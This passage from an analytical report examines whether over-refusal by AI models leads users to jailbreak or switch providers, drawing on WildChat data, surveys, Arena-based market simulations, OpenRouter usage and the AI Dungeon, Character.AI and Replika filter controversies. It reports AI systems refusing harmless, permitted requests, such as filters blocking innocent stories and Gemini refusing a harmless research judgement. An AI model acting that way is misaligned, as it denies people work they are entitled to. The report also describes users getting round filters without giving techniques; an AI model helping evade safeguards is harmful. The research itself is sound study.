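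The idea that refusals change users' attitudes toward them is mostly conjecture. Kireyev describes some persistent GPT-3.5 users as treating refusals as obstacles to get past, but they may have had that attitude before their first refusal. Zheng and colleagues interpret their experiment as showing that what models do shapes what users believe models should do. If that is right, a model that often refuses harmless requests might change how users see refusals in general. However, their experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show beliefs changing with experience.

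These studies have no direct evidence for the last step, from getting round mistaken refusals to getting round justified ones. It is at least feasible, because jailbreaking doesn't take much expertise. Inie and colleagues cite a 92-person experiment by Yu and colleagues in which participants without specialist training jailbroke models. But people can treat some rules as silly and still respect others. The gardener may also have learned only to explain herself better, which providers should welcome.

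### Jailbreakers who want what providers forbid

Many people who jailbreak models seem to want the forbidden content itself. Deshmukh and colleagues classed 43.5% of the story prompts they found in WildChat as explicit, compared with 8.5% of prompts in the whole collection. To compare how long people kept revising, they grouped each story prompt with its later revisions. Among people who wrote both explicit and other stories, the explicit groups were 1.78 times as large. They were still 1.54 times as large when the model had refused nothing, so most of the difference came from people's interest in the material, not from refusals. Users of AI Dungeon and Character.AI, two apps for interactive stories and role-play, have also tried to get round content filters.

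Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of the groups that contained a jailbreak, it was already in the first prompt, before the model could have refused any version of that story. They conclude that jailbreaking is typically a strategy people start with, not a reaction to refusal.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the over-refusal explanation, in which someone asks plainly, is refused and then tries a jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that users learn evasion from refusals, because a user who expected a refusal after earlier ones would also put a jailbreak in the first prompt of the next story. The figure may also reflect a few very active people, since one inferred user accounted for 5,560 of the 24,291 groups.

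Explicit content is not always harmful. A provider may prohibit an erotic story about two adults even if it hurts nobody. Some jailbreakers are therefore making harmless requests for forbidden content, so an estimate of how much jailbreaking comes from over-refusal depends on whether researchers count refusals of these requests as over-refusal.

Stated motives don't resolve this, because innocent users and people with bad purposes would both say they were doing nothing wrong. People can also use curiosity as an excuse, since it sounds better than admitting they wanted abusive material. Grosse and Ebert kept their survey anonymous to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but they could not check what participants had asked for.

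### What data could separate the explanations

A better test would follow the same users over time and label each request for harm. The label should describe the request without its jailbreak wording, because that wording could make a harmless request, such as one for a birthday poem, look dangerous. The test should also record separately whether the provider's policy allowed the request, because a request for an erotic story may break the policy without being harmful.

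Researchers could then apply Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts to harmless requests, and look at what users did in later conversations instead of in their next message:

$$\text{taught evasion} = P(J \mid \text{refused}) - P(J \mid \text{answered})$$

Here J means that the user tries a jailbreak in a later request on another subject. In a hypothetical example, if 6% of falsely refused users and 4% of other users did this, false refusals would have led 2% of the users who received them to try a jailbreak. If most jailbreakers start out wanting forbidden content, the two rates should be about equal, and most jailbreaks should accompany harmful or prohibited requests from the start.

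The later requests also need labels showing whether they are harmful. If the extra jailbreaks all sought harmless help, such as gardening advice, false refusals would waste people's time without making anyone less safe.

Researchers could run a rough version of this test on WildChat, which includes timestamps and hashed IP addresses, but not on LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose public release has neither timestamps nor user identifiers. Kireyev has released refusal labels and risk scores for both datasets, but that analysis left out the blandest prompts, so researchers would have to add them back and judge many of them by hand.

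Identifying users would be harder. Deshmukh and colleagues treated different IP addresses that sent nearly identical prompts as one person, because someone may switch networks. But two strangers who copied the same jailbreak from a forum would then count as one user, and one of them might appear to have learned from the other's refusals. WildChat also doesn't show what people had already learned on ChatGPT's own site. A provider with account histories could avoid much of this problem, although its records wouldn't show what users had learned from other people.

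## Whether refusals make users change providers

When one company's assistant refuses a request, the user can take it to another's. If ChatGPT refuses to write a torture scene for a novelist, for example, she might complain but keep using ChatGPT. She might ask xAI's chatbot Grok to write that scene and use ChatGPT for everything else. She might also cancel her ChatGPT subscription and use the free version, or move all her work to Grok.

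Researchers have measured complaints and the use of several services, and counted some past switches, but it is much less clear how many of those switches happened because of refusals. Kireyev's estimates cover people who stop writing within a conversation, not people who close their accounts. Comparing assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok doesn't isolate the effect of refusals either, because they also differ in ability, style, speed and cost.

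### What people who use several assistants report

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI services in late 2025, recruiting mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity, and through professional networks. The survey received 388 responses, but only 180 people completed every section. Most comparisons between services use a second wave of 237 people. About 80% of those who gave their background used AI chat daily, and software developers were the largest group. Such people probably know more about the alternatives than most users do.

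| What a user might do | What the survey found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complain | 26 of 170 answers about frustrations concerned censorship | Whether these people did anything about it |
| Use a second service | 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two services in six months, and 52.9% at least three | Why they used more than one |
| Cancel | If the price rose by 25%, 20.3% of 69 paying ChatGPT users would switch to a competitor and 14.5% would stop using AI tools | Whether refusals would have a similar effect |
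| Switch | 21 people had switched to Gemini as their main assistant, 14 to Claude, 12 to ChatGPT, 8 to Mistral and 6 to Grok | Why they switched, and whether they still used the old one |

In the paper's survey, 170 of the 329 open-ended answers were about frustrations. Of these, 38 mentioned hallucination (22.4%), 26 censorship (15.3%) and 17 forgotten context. The other 159 answers named a feature that people wanted, most often image and video generation, longer memory, better accuracy, or web access with sources. The paper describes hallucination and content moderation as the two most persistent frustrations in the 329 answers, but a single survey can't show whether complaints persist.

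Awan and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are rough, because they sorted the answers themselves and nobody independent checked the sorting. Their censorship category includes both over-refusal and blocks on creative writing, some of which the companies' policies may have required. Still, people could have named anything, and censorship came up in roughly one answer in seven, which suggests that it bothers a fair number of frequent users.

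It is less clear that refusals make users leave a provider. Users complained disproportionately about censorship by ChatGPT and Claude, yet 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude came from ChatGPT. Claude would have been an odd choice if refusals had been their main reason for leaving. Claude's users gave its suitability for work and the quality of its answers as their strongest reasons for adopting it.

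Grok is a more plausible example of a service that gains from other companies' refusals. Its 26 users rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5, the highest rating that reason received for any service. Five of the six people who had switched to Grok came from ChatGPT. But six people are too few to conclude much from, and someone who likes Grok's content policy may like its politics more than its willingness to answer. Grok's users were also no more satisfied overall than ChatGPT's, rating it 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT.

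Grok is also a hosted assistant, and the survey did not cover uncensored models. The nearest comparison is Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which 28 of the 237 people had used. Its satisfaction score of 2.95 was the lowest of the seven, and most of its users used it through another company's interface.

Using several services may even make full switching less likely. Someone who already uses three assistants can paste a refused request into another one without cancelling anything, so the first company loses a few requests but keeps the customer. Awan and colleagues conclude from the widespread use of several services that switching costs are negligible. That is plausible for a single request but less so for someone moving all their work.

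### Simulating a market from votes

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate which AI models people would choose in a market. They used a discrete choice model, a standard way of estimating how people pick one option from several. In it, users decide whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and they choose the AI model that offers the best reply, allowing for the chance that it refuses.

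A simplified version shows how refusals affect such a model. Let q be the quality of an AI model's answers and r the chance that it refuses, and suppose that a refusal is worth nothing to the user. The value of model j is then

$$V_j = (1-r_j)\,q_j$$

and a standard formula converts the values into market shares:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

The model with the highest value gets the largest share of the market, but not all of it, because tastes vary. For example, if a proprietary model's answers were worth 3 and an open model's were worth 2, the proprietary model would get the larger share, but some users would still choose the open one.

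| Prompts and refusal rates | Proprietary model's share | Open model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts, neither model refuses | 73% | 27% |
| Risky prompts, proprietary refuses 60%, open refuses 10% | 35% | 65% |
| Risky prompts, both refuse 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Risky prompts, both refuse 10% | 71% | 29% |

The open model gives worse answers, but it wins most of the risky prompts in the second row because it usually answers them. Kireyev and Vitorino find a similar pattern in the Arena data. Proprietary models give better replies and hold larger market shares, but they refuse more often, which lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

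The last two rows show why a uniform moderation rule could increase market concentration, as Kireyev and Vitorino warn. Once every model refuses equally often, the open model loses its one advantage, and the proprietary model takes the larger share whether the common rule is strict or lenient. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt reach a related theoretical conclusion, that new companies can enter the market more easily when companies have to balance several objectives. Kireyev and Vitorino therefore see a trade-off between safety and competition, and use their model to find the moderation policies that give the best available combinations of the two.

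Their result gives some support to the idea that people leave cautious models for less careful ones. But a model ought to refuse many risky prompts, so the share that open models gain doesn't measure over-refusal. A uniform rule would also work less neatly in practice than in a simulation, because people could still run altered copies of open-weight models on their own computers, and a strict rule might give them more reason to.

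### What a simulated share leaves out

A simulated market share is the share a model would win if people chose according to the preferences in the data and the market worked as the researcher assumed. It is not a count of customers. Visitors to Arena learn the models' names only after voting, so they are not choosing a provider when they vote.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, shows that estimating market demand from Arena votes requires many assumptions. Caoui first estimated how much Arena users value features of a reply, such as its tone and formatting. He then estimated the value of a whole model by averaging over a mix of prompts that mirrors real use of ChatGPT. The choice of prompts matters for refusals because Arena users may send an unusually large number of risky ones.

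Caoui also had to assume how people choose between services. Using a simulation, he estimated that new models made users 38% better off between July 2024 and July 2025 if they pick the best model for each prompt, and 54% better off if they pick one company and use it for everything. Most people probably do something in between.

With refusals, this assumption can decide whether anybody leaves. Take the invented example again, with the proprietary model refusing 60% of risky prompts and the open model 10%. A person who chooses afresh each time will often take risky prompts to the open model. But if a person must use one model for everything, and a share x of their prompts are risky, the average values are

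$$V_{\text{proprietary}} = 3 - 1.8x \qquad V_{\text{open}} = 2 - 0.2x$$

The open model is the better choice only if more than 62.5% of a user's requests are risky. Someone who makes risky requests 5% of the time would do better to keep the proprietary model despite its refusals. In a simulation, open models could therefore receive most of the risky prompts even if hardly anyone gave up their main assistant.

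### What developers do on OpenRouter

Usage records suggest that people don't move easily between proprietary and open models. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one API, so changing models takes little technical work. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) analysed 27 weeks of OpenRouter's public usage data, from August 2025 to February 2026. Lisk wrote the paper under an academic adviser, and nothing in it indicates that it was peer reviewed.

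The study estimates how a change in one product's price affects the use of another. Individual models' prices hardly moved, so Lisk combined the 53 models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models or its cheap ones. A product's average price varies more, partly because customers shift between the models in it.

The results are cross-elasticities, which measure the percentage change in demand for one product when another's price rises by 1%. Among the ten most used products, the average was 0.126 for two products of the same type (both open or both proprietary) and 0.008 for products of different types. At these averages, a 10% rise in the price of one proprietary product would increase use of another proprietary product by about 1.3% and use of an open one by less than 0.1%.

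That ratio is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 10.3 to 49.3, and the paper's robustness tables give 13.4 for what is labelled as the same baseline. The ratio also depends on Lisk's guess that the whole market is twice as large as the usage observed on OpenRouter. If the market is 2.5 times as large, the ratio rises to 52, and if it is three times as large, the model breaks down. The safer conclusion is that substitution between the two types was weak.

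Lisk's result may still be compatible with Kireyev and Vitorino's picture of open models picking up the prompts that proprietary ones refuse. Lisk measured responses to price, and people may respond differently to refusals. A developer whose model becomes 10% more expensive still has a working product, but one whose model refuses a task the product depends on has to find another model or drop the task.

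The two findings could have the same cause. Developers with risky prompts may have already settled on open models because proprietary ones refused. They would then have little reason to switch back when a price changed, and Lisk would see two separate groups. Price could also explain the separation. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than proprietary ones of similar intelligence, so a modest price change would rarely alter which type was cheaper.

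In Lisk's raw data, open models handled 25% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through OpenRouter. This figure reflects actual rather than simulated use, but it doesn't show how much of that use began with a refusal. Other research on OpenRouter suggests that many developers are reluctant to leave closed models. Caoui describes a study by Nagle and Yue in which users kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better.

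Businesses also seem to spread their use across models less than the enthusiasts in Awan and colleagues' survey do. Caoui, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms give the vast majority of their work to a single model. If a refusal led such a firm to switch, the effect might be larger, because nearly all of its use would move at once. But switching would also take more work, since the firm may have adapted its prompts and other software to one model.

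### When ChatGPT changed its rules, or planned to

A change in one assistant's rules could be a better test, because the same customers would get more or fewer refusals while much else stayed the same. ChatGPT has recently had several changes that look suitable, but each has a problem.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. This made ChatGPT more cautious, but users still got a reply. Any users who cancelled may have disliked the replacement model or the loss of control more than any refusal.

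Users can become attached to a particular model. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing GPT-5 because people still preferred the older model's style. Users' preferences can therefore change a company's decision, but this case concerned style rather than refusals, and it doesn't show how many people left or would have left.

The planned "adult mode" was more directly about refusals, because it would have let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in October 2025. CIOL's *OpenAI Pushes Back ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ As It Reworks Personalisation* reports that OpenAI expected to launch it that December but prioritized improving the main product. Adult mode would have needed a system that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, which OpenAI introduced worldwide in January 2026.

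The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was concentrating on other products. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In early September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

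OpenAI did not loosen the rule, so nobody can compare subscriptions before and after. Even if it had, a rise in subscriptions would not by itself have shown that refusals had driven customers away, because erotica could also attract people who had never used ChatGPT. To test that, OpenAI would need to check whether fewer adults whose erotic requests ChatGPT had already refused cancelled after the change than would have cancelled without it.

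Smaller, unannounced changes might make better tests, because most customers would learn of them only when the model refused a request, so publicity would not distort the result much. The audits by Dai and colleagues show roughly when a model began to refuse more requests on a subject, such as GPT-5 on medication abortion. A provider could compare people who had asked about that subject with people who had not, before and after that date. Suppose monthly cancellations rose from 3% to 5% in the first group and from 3% to 4% in the second. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the new refusals would account for about one extra cancellation per hundred people each month.

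Such a comparison would need account records, which providers rarely publish. It would also miss people who kept their subscription but asked another service about the refused subject, unless they let researchers see their use of other services.

### Professionals whose work a model refuses

People who use AI models for work have more reason than most to switch models after a refusal, because a refusal can delay paid work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that models increasingly coordinate the steps of biological research. If a model refuses one step, the steps that depend on it may not run.

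RefusalBench tests how models respond to legitimate research prompts. It has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same while the biological risk changes from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). The researchers added 15 prompts that a model should refuse, because a model that refused nothing would otherwise look ideal. A laboratory could use such a test to find a hosted model that suits its work before considering an open-weight one, but the benchmark doesn't measure what laboratories do after a refusal.

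Lantern, an organisation that makes tools for getting round internet censorship, reports that Lipphardt et al. tried to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in their research on moderation, to judge which of two replies was more heavily moderated. Gemini blocked every attempt and cited safety, although the task would not have produced anything harmful. The researchers could still use two other hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed all the same judgements.

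Security staff may find it harder to get help from another hosted model, because any provider may struggle to distinguish requests to analyse malicious code from requests to write it. But vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos version of Anthropic's model, so a security team may get help without changing provider.

A team may move to an open-weight model for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as keeping a client's confidential files on its own machines. Attributing a move to over-refusal would require a record showing that the hosted model refused a harmless task and that the same team then gave that task to the open-weight model. It would also help to know whether the team tried another hosted model first, since one that answered would have removed the need to leave hosted assistants.

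## AI Dungeon and Character.AI after their content filters

AI Dungeon and Character.AI both angered users with filters on sexual content. AI Dungeon turned its filter on in April 2021, and within days thousands of people had gathered around a new rival. Character.AI faced petitions against its filter in early 2023 but kept growing until at least mid-2024. Unlike Arena's voters, these users had saved stories, favourite characters and sometimes subscriptions to lose, so the two cases come closer to showing when people actually leave. But the evidence is press reports, company statements and rough counts, none of which track individual users from one service to another.

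### How AI Dungeon came to filter stories

In AI Dungeon, the player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019. It had over 2 million monthly users in 2020, according to TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*. In July 2020 the game began using GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

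Many AI Dungeon players wrote erotica. One player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories from four days in April 2021, and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. The model also introduced sexual themes unprompted, and from the game's early months players noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of which company raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed players prompting the game for sexual stories about children, and that it asked Latitude to respond immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its policy to prohibit such stories.

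Latitude agreed with the ban but says it had very little time to build a filter. The alternative was to adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude rushed out its own filter because it thought OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. When a story triggered it, the player saw "The AI doesn't know what to say." That sounds like a technical problem, although the real reason was policy. Latitude published an explanation the next day, but players were already speculating about censorship and privacy.

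### Why players were angry

Few of the players reporters quoted objected to banning sexual stories about children. Some worried about what Latitude would ban next. One wrote on the day of the test that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to get invested in a product whose rules could keep expanding. Anyone who wanted the banned stories had good reason not to tell a reporter.

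Players also complained that the filter blocked innocent stories. In the best-known example, a player mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after the player used a swear word. When the same player took the role of a mother, the game blocked scenes such as hugging her children goodbye before work. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, said these flags were mistakes. They are clear cases of over-refusal, because the stories were harmless and Latitude's own policy allowed them.

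Latitude's first system also banned accounts automatically, so a wrong flag could lose a player their account as well as block a scene. Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. The game could produce forbidden scenes by itself, because the data Latitude had used to train its model included unsafe material, which members of the game's community found. Latitude says it then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too.

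Players were at least as angry about the loss of privacy as about the wrong flags. Latitude's staff reviewed flagged stories, including private ones, and if a flag seemed correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Some players had used the game to explore sexual fantasies involving adults, which they had shared with almost nobody. Another player had used it to deal with having been sexually abused as a child, and told Vice that the review was like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

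Latitude made this worse by communicating badly. Three weeks after the filter went live, it had published nothing further to answer the complaints, according to Utah Business. Latitude admits in *2021 API Vulnerability* that it was also too slow to disclose the security flaw, which had exposed players' stories that same April.

On 27 May, Latitude learned that somebody had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories to 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* attributes the leak to a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says it had not known that the contractor's employer had any of its players' stories. The leak confirmed some of the players' fears, but it can't explain why the first players left, because players had begun looking for alternatives a month earlier.

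The ban, the wrong flags, the human review and the company's silence all came within a few days, so we can't tell how many players would have left over the wrong flags alone. Privacy probably mattered a lot, since the service that gained most visibly from the revolt advertised encryption.

### NovelAI and the players who left

AI Dungeon's Google Play rating had once been as high as 4.8 but was down to 2.6 within three weeks of the filter's introduction. The drop shows players' anger more than how many left, because players set out to lower the rating and could leave bad reviews without quitting the game. Wired reports many claims of cancelled subscriptions but no total.

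The best evidence that players left is the growth of NovelAI, a story-writing service that launched on 28 April 2021, two days after the filter. CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power, says that the founders had a working prototype within two days of starting to work together. A reporter for Utah Business watched NovelAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, grow from zero to over 6,000 members in a few days, before the service was ready for even early testing. NovelAI (2024) counts its anniversary from 16 June, around the time it released its first story models.

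NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers after about three months, according to CoreWeave, which had an interest in presenting its customer as a success. The registered users were equal to 2% of the 2 million people who played AI Dungeon each month in 2020. But the subscribers were equal to about half of AI Dungeon's daily players in 2021, which OpenAI's website put at just over 20,000. NovelAI may have attracted a small share of all players and a much larger share of the most devoted ones. Some of its users had probably never played AI Dungeon, and others may have kept using both.

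NovelAI promised the encrypted stories and freedom of expression that the angriest players wanted, and it let people load their old files and continue where they had stopped. It ran on GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control. The move to NovelAI resembles the displacement that critics of over-refusal describe, although users didn't have to run the model on their own computers. GPT-Neo was much smaller than GPT-3, so many who moved probably accepted worse writing in return for privacy and freedom.

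The revolt also changed AI Dungeon. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes a mid-August update in which Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass it to a slower model of Latitude's own instead of blocking it. In effect, Latitude itself moved the refused requests to a less restricted system, which gave players less reason to look for one elsewhere. It kept its own ban on sexual content involving children.

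Latitude ended human review of private stories the same month, and later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier. It now says it never moderates unpublished content. An automatic filter still blocks sexual content involving minors, and Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* warns players that the filter makes mistakes. AI Dungeon survived, and GamesBeat described it in 2026 as having a community of millions of players, although this seems to be a cumulative total that can't be compared with the monthly figure from 2020.

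### Character.AI's filter and the petitions

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created, such as figures from games, films and books. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. In January 2023 its staff wrote on Reddit that the service would never support pornography, which its terms already prohibited.

Many users wanted a switch to turn the filter off. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI NSFW toggle could eventually become a premium perk* (2023) reports that a petition for one gained over 20,000 signatures in three months. A similar petition, *Make Character.AI Filter free!*, has 2,155. The Decoder reports that one protester went to Shazeer's home in Palo Alto with the message "Free the waifus", a reference to female anime characters.

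The company did not give in, and the service kept growing. The most recent figure in the table comes from a venture capitalist's social media post quoted in 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*.

| When | Reported use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Over 100 million visits a month | PiunikaWeb |
| Later in 2023 | Over 200 million visits a month, and about 5 million users of the app | The Decoder |
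| Mid-2024 | Over 250 million visits and about 20 million users a month | 404 Media |

These are rough figures from different sources, but the rise is too large for differences in measurement alone to explain. The larger petition's 20,000 signatures equal about 0.4% of the app's 5 million users. More people surely disliked the filter than signed. Some left or tried alternatives such as Chai, an app that didn't censor sexual content, but too few left to stop the growth.

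Users could also stay and get round the filter. A Reddit forum collected advice on having sexual conversations with the characters despite it, and PiunikaWeb found that this worked for people with enough time and patience. People have less reason to leave if they can get round a filter. Character.AI later penalized at least some users for trying. The petition *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai* objects to a 24-hour lockout after a single serious trigger.

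The filter also seems to have blocked stories without sexual content. In mid-2024 one user said that a character based on a *Street Fighter* fighter would no longer fight, and that the filter kept interfering although they didn't use the site for anything sexual. The company told 404 Media that it had made no major changes, but that some users might have encountered a test. Another user, who liked dark stories, said they sometimes closed the app when the filter kept appearing. Kireyev's method would count that as a lost conversation, although this person was evidently still using the service.

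### The lawsuits and the limits on minors

Many of Character.AI's users were teenagers, and from 2024 the company faced lawsuits from families who said it had harmed their children. One mother, Doe (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee that in autumn 2024 she became the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company for endangering a child. Her suit names the company, its founders and Google. Families of users who killed themselves after using the service have also sued. Kentucky sued the company and its founders too, in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*.

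Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers could keep their accounts and use some other features. The company had already tried parental controls and stricter filters.

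Unlike a refusal, this restriction depends on who is asking, so a 16-year-old lost the harmless conversations along with the dangerous ones. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* (2026), by researchers who studied the service's Discord community, describes some of the harmless ones. They analysed 2,236 posts that users aged 13 to 17 had written before the ban. Some of these teenagers used characters for comfort during their periods or for a pep talk before a maths test, and one had written a saga three books long. The researchers were studying how young people used the service, so the posts don't show how common harm was or where the teenagers went after the ban.

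### From the ban to bankruptcy

Adults had new complaints in 2026. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts about advertisements, limits on free use, the loss of popular models, new content filters and age checks. Some of the harshest comments were about a new model that people found generic and overdramatic. Users had set up several Reddit forums to protest or look for alternatives, but anger over the age checks did not always lead to organised action. Simon's *Boycott Character.ai*, a petition asking people to try other apps because of the checks, has 63 signatures.

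On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating under court supervision. According to its *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company hopes to find a buyer and will close the service if no suitable one appears. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, gives a deadline of 17 December. The service was still running at the time of the announcement.

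Published accounts of Character.AI's bankruptcy point mainly to costs rather than to users leaving over its filters. The company spent about $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or $7 million a month, while its total revenue had reached only $5.3 million a month by August, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026). Its revenue was rising at the time. Rijo reports that monthly advertising sales grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation. Heavy use can therefore cause such a company to lose money, and the departure of a user who pays nothing might even help its finances.

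Safety problems probably contributed to the bankruptcy in other ways. The company mentions legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, writes that the bankruptcy should not have surprised anyone who had followed the company. Lawsuits are expensive, and the ban on open-ended chat for minors removed much of the service's appeal to a large group of users. But these problems came from the harms and the response to them, and don't show that adults left because a character refused a harmless request.

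Rising revenue doesn't rule out a loss of users, because advertisements and in-app purchases can bring in more money from fewer people. The forums show that some users wanted to leave, but not how many left or whether they chose another filtered service, an uncensored one or none.

### Why the outcomes differed

Neither case is purely one of over-refusal, because both companies were responding to real harms. Latitude was trying to stop sexual stories about children. Character.AI prohibited pornography on a service popular with teenagers, and later restricted those teenagers after families sued. The filters blocked harmless stories as a side effect. A player who left AI Dungeon because staff could read their stories would have left even if the filter had made no mistakes, and so would a Character.AI user who wanted erotica.

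Timing probably best explains the different outcomes. AI Dungeon's players had had well over a year of relative freedom and privacy in their writing when Latitude suddenly restricted both. Character.AI made its position clear within months of launching, and most later users joined with the filter already in place. People who cared most about sexual content may never have joined, which would make Character.AI's users look more tolerant of the filter than people in general. Character.AI's growth therefore doesn't prove that the filter was harmless to the business, since it might have grown faster without one. Replika, a companion app, is more like AI Dungeon because it removed erotic role-play for existing users in 2023.

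Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, may also have kept people on Character.AI. By 2023 it had 16 million characters, most of them made by users, and a smaller rival could not match that library. AI Dungeon had more than 70,000 public scenarios, but players mostly valued their private stories, which they could take with them to NovelAI. Their Reddit and Discord communities may even have made leaving easier, since thousands of players could hear about the same alternative on the same day.

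Price is a weaker explanation. Character.AI was free until May 2023 and kept a free version after that, while some of its uncensored competitors charged. AI Dungeon's most devoted players were more likely to be paying already, so a subscription to NovelAI could replace one they had cancelled. The complaints of 2026 fit this explanation, because they grew when free users of Character.AI got more advertisements and tighter limits. But the models and filters changed in the same period, so the growth in complaints can't all be attributed to price.

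The quality of the alternatives only partly explains whether users looked elsewhere. When AI Dungeon's players revolted, Utah Business could find no working competitor, and thousands of people joined a waitlist for one that would use a weaker model. Character.AI's users had several working alternatives in 2023 and mostly stayed. 404 Media notes that the sites where people build their own uncensored characters tend to require more technical skill, which may have put off casual users. Still, the lack of a good alternative did not stop AI Dungeon's players from looking for one, and it gave a few of them a reason to build their own.

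Users' age may also matter. Teenagers may find it harder than adults to pay for a subscription or pass an adult site's age check, and many teenagers on Character.AI wanted comfort or adventure stories that the filter mostly allowed. The growth figures don't separate adults from minors, so they aren't evidence either way.

The November 2025 ban offers a better way to study age. Users just under 18 lost open-ended chat on a known date, while those just over 18 kept it, and the two groups are otherwise very similar. If 17-year-olds took up uncensored services much more often than 18-year-olds in the following months, the ban would be the likely cause. A researcher would need to reach people outside the service and allow for teenagers who kept access by lying about their age.

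## Replika after the removal of erotic role-play

Replika is a companion app in which each user chats with one character, who can act as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed the characters' ability to take part in erotic role-play, which users call ERP. Like AI Dungeon's players, Replika's users lost a feature they already had. Researchers have studied their distress through forum posts, surveys and experiments, but there is almost no evidence on whether they moved to other apps.

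### How Luka sold intimacy

Luka marketed Replika as a "virtual friend" that could improve users' emotional well-being. Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* reported that the app was free but earned about $2 million a month from extras such as voice chats.

Romance was a large part of what Replika's subscribers paid for. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* gives the subscription price as $69.99 a year, or $300 for life. Paying users could choose a relationship status, and most chose a romantic one. Only subscribers could use erotic role-play.

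According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, users collected advertisements promising sexual or erotic content as proof that Luka had lured them in. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said the company decided to allow romantic conversations because users reported feeling less lonely and sad.

*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes one such relationship. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker, was lonely after closing his business during the pandemic and created a companion called Lily Rose. Over three years, their friendship became a romance that often included sexual role-play.

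### The Italian order, the removal and the return

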